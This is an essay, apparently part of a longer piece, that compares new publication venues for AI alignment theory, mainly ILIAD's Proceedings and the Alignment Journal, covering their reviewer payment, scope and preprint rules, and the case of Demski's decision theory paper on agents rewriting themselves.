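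The two venues are a partial test of the explanations. Both look for reviewers who know the subject and try to save authors some work, but neither changes what theorists are paid for. If theorists submit many more papers, a lack of reviewers and the work of turning forum posts into papers were probably holding them back. Otherwise, funding or a dislike of publishing looks more important.

### ILIAD's first issue

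The organisers gave their reasons in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). They thought abstract, long-term alignment research did not fit well in academic journals, and that academics and alignment researchers each had some fair complaints about the other. Some academics thought alignment work was sloppy, neglected earlier literature and often rediscovered known results. Some alignment researchers thought academia was slow, incremental and too attached to credentials. Examples of both problems are easy to find, such as infra-Bayesianism's rediscovered update rule and Armstrong's seven rejections.

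About 120 people attended the conference in Berkeley. The organisers worried most that too few people would submit papers, but enough did, and the overall quality was good. The nine papers came out more than eight months after the conference, a delay the organisers called silly. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* had taken about eight months to review and publish Kosoy's much longer paper on bandits.

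Part of the trouble was that the organisers randomly assigned everyone who submitted a paper two other papers to review. Even though the reviewers were all alignment researchers, they often had to judge work outside their expertise. The organisers also had little experience of running a review process, and it was not their main priority.

Enough people submitted papers, which is some evidence that theorists will write them when they have somewhere suitable to send them. I would not put much weight on this, because a workshop paper takes less work than a journal article, the conference provided a deadline and an audience, and it is unclear how many of the authors were independent.

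### Any format, and paid reviews

The organisers changed most of this for the second issue, which was tied to the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY. Authors could submit in any format, even Microsoft Word, and the organisers would typeset the paper after acceptance. Someone with a post already formatted for the Alignment Forum would have to do little more than approve the converted version. This spares authors the hours on margins and diagrams that Manheim resented, but they must spend time on arguments and citations as before. Authors could still publish the same work elsewhere.

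Reviewers were to get $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's contents, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months.

They were also generous about scope. When one researcher asked whether they would consider a taxonomy of what different fields mean by "agent", they replied that they would love to see one. They preferred giving a worthwhile paper an imperfect review to giving it none, if no other venue could review it much better.

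The only results so far come from the Alignment Journal, whose editors described the experiment when planning their own rules. Each paper got about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, for a total of about $850 including the reviewer abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference, so the deadline may have motivated them as much as the money. When the journal's team published this account on 7 April 2026, seven months after the conference, the reviewers had not yet been paid or asked what they thought of the scheme. The numbers of submissions and acceptances and the total turnaround time do not seem to be public.

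### An agency theory paper gets through

At least three papers were accepted. Two are about neural networks. The third, "Communication & Trust" by Abram Demski, is an agency theory paper about when an agent would want to rewrite its own way of making decisions.

A standard example shows why it might. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, they give the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on tails. With a reliable predictor, an agent that pays gains on average

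½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950

while one that refuses gains nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $100, and it refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to turn itself into an agent that pays.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent carries out whatever plan looked best before it saw the coin, so it pays and has no reason to change itself. Demski wanted to know how far this generalises. It cannot hold for every problem, since a problem might penalise agents for using updateless decision theory, whatever they choose. So Demski defined a class of "fair" problems, which penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. The agent must also have certain ways to communicate with itself at other times, because otherwise it might rewrite itself just to send a message.

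Demski's first theorem shows that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

The paper builds on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Daniel Herrmann, one of the philosophers who had helped write *Cartesian Frames*, wrote its reviewer abstract. He thought the account of fairness could be useful to decision theory more broadly, but warned that the formalism was dense, the theorems needed strong assumptions, and readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

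A large machine learning conference would have struggled to find a reviewer as well prepared as Herrmann. Herrmann had co-written a paper on the framework whose latest application was under review, which also shows how small the field is. Reviewers like Herrmann can check details that outsiders would miss, but they may share the author's assumptions, as forum readers often do.

In the reviewer abstract for one of the other papers, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, the anonymous reviewer placed the main result in the existing literature, which forum comments often failed to do. The reviewer called the result a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known results.

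None of this adds an archival publication to the record of agency theory, because the Proceedings are non-archival.

### The Alignment Journal so far

The Alignment Journal is meant to be archival. Its editors announced it in early 2026 and later began inviting submissions of selected papers. They planned to open submissions to everyone in October. No announcement of that opening is known, nor is any accepted paper, so no forum result appears to have reached print this way yet.

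According to the Alignment Journal, its eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. Kosoy is one of them, and others work at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who devised the now standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, run the journal day to day.

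The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more money. The editors do not plan to charge authors, which matters to people who have no university to pay a publication fee.

| | Proceedings, first issue | Proceedings, second issue | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Other authors, at random | Recruited, plus volunteers | Recruited, plus volunteers |
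| Pay per review | None known | $200 to $400 | $500 to $2,000 planned |
| Time to publication | Over eight months | Two months for review intended | About one month, eventually |
| Preprint required | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Archival | No | No | Yes |

The scope suits agency theory unusually well. The editors list agent foundations, decision theory and causal inference among the topics they especially welcome. A paper's main claim should still matter if every model, dataset and benchmark it mentions were deleted. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong".

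Papers also have to be correct, deepen understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They do not have to be strictly new, so a good synthesis or translation of older forum material could qualify. The editors would also like more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Demski's forum post on learning norms, whose candidate solution fell short, is roughly this kind of work.

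### Finding reviewers and paying them

The editors have thought hardest about reviewers. In one version of their plan, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the review is excellent. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

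Papers that introduce a new framework tend to be long, which makes them expensive to review. The full *Logical Induction* paper has over 120 pages, so a standard review at these rates would cost at least $2,500 if every page counted, but appendices do not count and the editors may cap the length. The editors acknowledge that paying by the page gives them a reason to favour short papers, but they think this can be appropriate because long papers take reviewers more time.

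Payment has other risks. Reviewers might argue about whether their work was excellent, and editors might favor their friends. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept the money, so the editors plan to let reviewers give it to a charity instead. They have said they will change or drop the scheme if it has bad effects.

Money does not help an editor who doesn't know whom to ask, so the Alignment Journal's editors are building a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Existing tools often rely on citations. The journal's team gives the extreme case of two communities that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. Software trained on citations would not connect them, but a language model might. Infra-Bayesianism and the economics of ambiguity were close to this case, so such a tool might have sent the 2020 sequence to an economist who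 knew the 1993 rule. Editors have given some positive reports of the tool's suggestions, but these are anecdotal.

The editors also intend to list each paper publicly once it passes their initial screening, so that anyone can volunteer to review it. This would bring in people who want to read the paper, which is one of the forum's main strengths. Outsiders could also work out which papers went to review but were never published, and so distinguish rejection from failure to submit, which is usually impossible. Some authors may not like that, although the editors say most of the feedback has been positive.

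Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but does not expect to do so at first. ILIAD's first issue is a good reason for caution about that timeline.

### Preprints and earlier versions

Authors must post a preprint on arXiv or one of four other servers before they submit to the journal. Many papers therefore still have to pass arXiv's moderation and meet its endorsement rule for newcomers, and their authors face its penalties for careless use of AI. The journal itself plans to let authors use AI freely if they take responsibility for the result.

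The editors make an exception to the preprint requirement for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow. Without it, a survey of selection theorems might be stuck, because arXiv's computer science section would require peer review first and the journal would require a preprint first. Because the exception covers types of paper, it may not help someone whose paper arXiv rejected for its tone, or without giving a reason, as happened to Byrnes. OSF, where Byrnes eventually put the series, is not on the journal's list. An author in this position would have to email the editors and ask.

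The rule on earlier publication could also be an obstacle for some of the best-known work. If a shorter version of a paper has appeared at a conference, the full version must add something substantial, and restoring omitted proofs is not enough. TARK published logical induction without its proofs, so the full paper would have to add much more than those. Forum posts should not be a problem, since the rule covers journals, conferences and workshops.

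### What remains hard to place

Some of the most typical forum writing would still have no venue. The editors reject without review any agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and any survey that lacks "deep synthesis". Wentworth's original post on selection theorems, which was mostly a research programme, would be a borderline case.

Speculative philosophy is even harder for a journal to handle. After the journal's announcement, a commenter asked whether it would take philosophy that was unsettled even in the author's mind but made some progress on what mattered. The commenter thought most of the key questions in alignment were of this kind. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. He also thought it risky for a new mathematical journal to publish work judged by less objective standards,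 since "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt it early on. But he saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters, and he asked for a list of philosophy papers that would show what to include.

The commenter would have submitted a decision theory paper by Yudkowsky but was less sure about a series of posts on the concept of agency. The posts were probably too unclear for a journal, and turning them into a good paper might mean cutting them to a fifth of their length. That would be a lot of work for the author, and help with typesetting would not reduce it much.

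The Proceedings' organisers were willing to review almost anything worthwhile that had no better venue. The journal's editors are more selective, partly because they want academics to respect it. I think this involves a trade-off, because acceptance is worth more to an author if the journal is known for rigour, but the papers that most need a new venue are often the ones whose rigour is hardest to judge.

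### Isolation and status

Years earlier, a critic commenting on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* had worried that such a journal would cut AI safety off further from mainstream AI research. The critic added that a narrow journal does little for an academic's prestige, so it could make a conventional career harder. The critic had published in journals and doubted that a new one would review papers better than the forum and informal discussion already did.

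The current editors want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, which is a reasonable way to address the worry about isolation if those reviewers agree to take part. Their first announcement was not a promising start. A reader complained that it seemed to be addressed to LessWrong and picked out phrases that might put off general academics. The editors replied that they were trying to reach both groups, that this was mostly how they talked, and that they would use more conventional language. Forum writers have the same problem when they write for a journal.

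An obscure journal's lack of prestige seems to matter mainly to people who need academic jobs, and they already had reasons to publish elsewhere. An independent theorist whose funder does not count papers loses little by choosing such a journal.

The editors warned that, if they ran the journal badly, it could become a bottleneck where people chased status. In the same announcement, they said they wanted participation to bring status, because otherwise busy researchers would have no career reason to write, review or edit. The journal could easily bring status and become a bottleneck. Their main safeguard is the reviewer abstract, which gives readers reasons to read or skip a paper so that they need not rely on the journal's name. But the editors also plan awards for the best papers, and they concede that awards chosen by editors would be less transparent and harder to appeal.

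Another critic would have preferred to see people paid to review posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. This would have avoided the need to convert posts into papers but done less to reach people who read neither site.

### Would independent theorists submit?

The new venues do not make grants depend on publishing papers, and for now a paper probably helps a grant-funded theorist about as much as it did before. Acceptance by the Alignment Journal may come to help with grant applications, because its editors hope to make the best research easier for funders to recognise.

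Better reviews and less formatting could still change the decision. In the earlier invented example, the grant-funded researcher needed a 62.5% chance of acceptance. Suppose that well-matched reviewers raise the value of feedback from 5 days to 10, and help with formatting cuts the cost from 30 days to 25. The researcher then needs a chance of

(25 − 10) / 40 = 37.5%

This is still higher than the acceptance rate at NeurIPS, but a good paper on agency might well have that chance of acceptance with editors who understand it. The journal has not published a target acceptance rate.

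Cartesian frames, finite factored sets, natural latents and factored space models are the most useful cases to watch. All four are already on arXiv and seem to fit the journal's scope, so most of the work is done. If the journal opens to everyone and none of them appears on its list of papers under review within a year or two, a shortage of suitable reviewers will look like a weaker explanation for their absence from journals. That explanation could still be right, because Garrabrant may not want to return to preprints from 2021, and the editors may decide that those preprints are no longer the most valuable ones to read.
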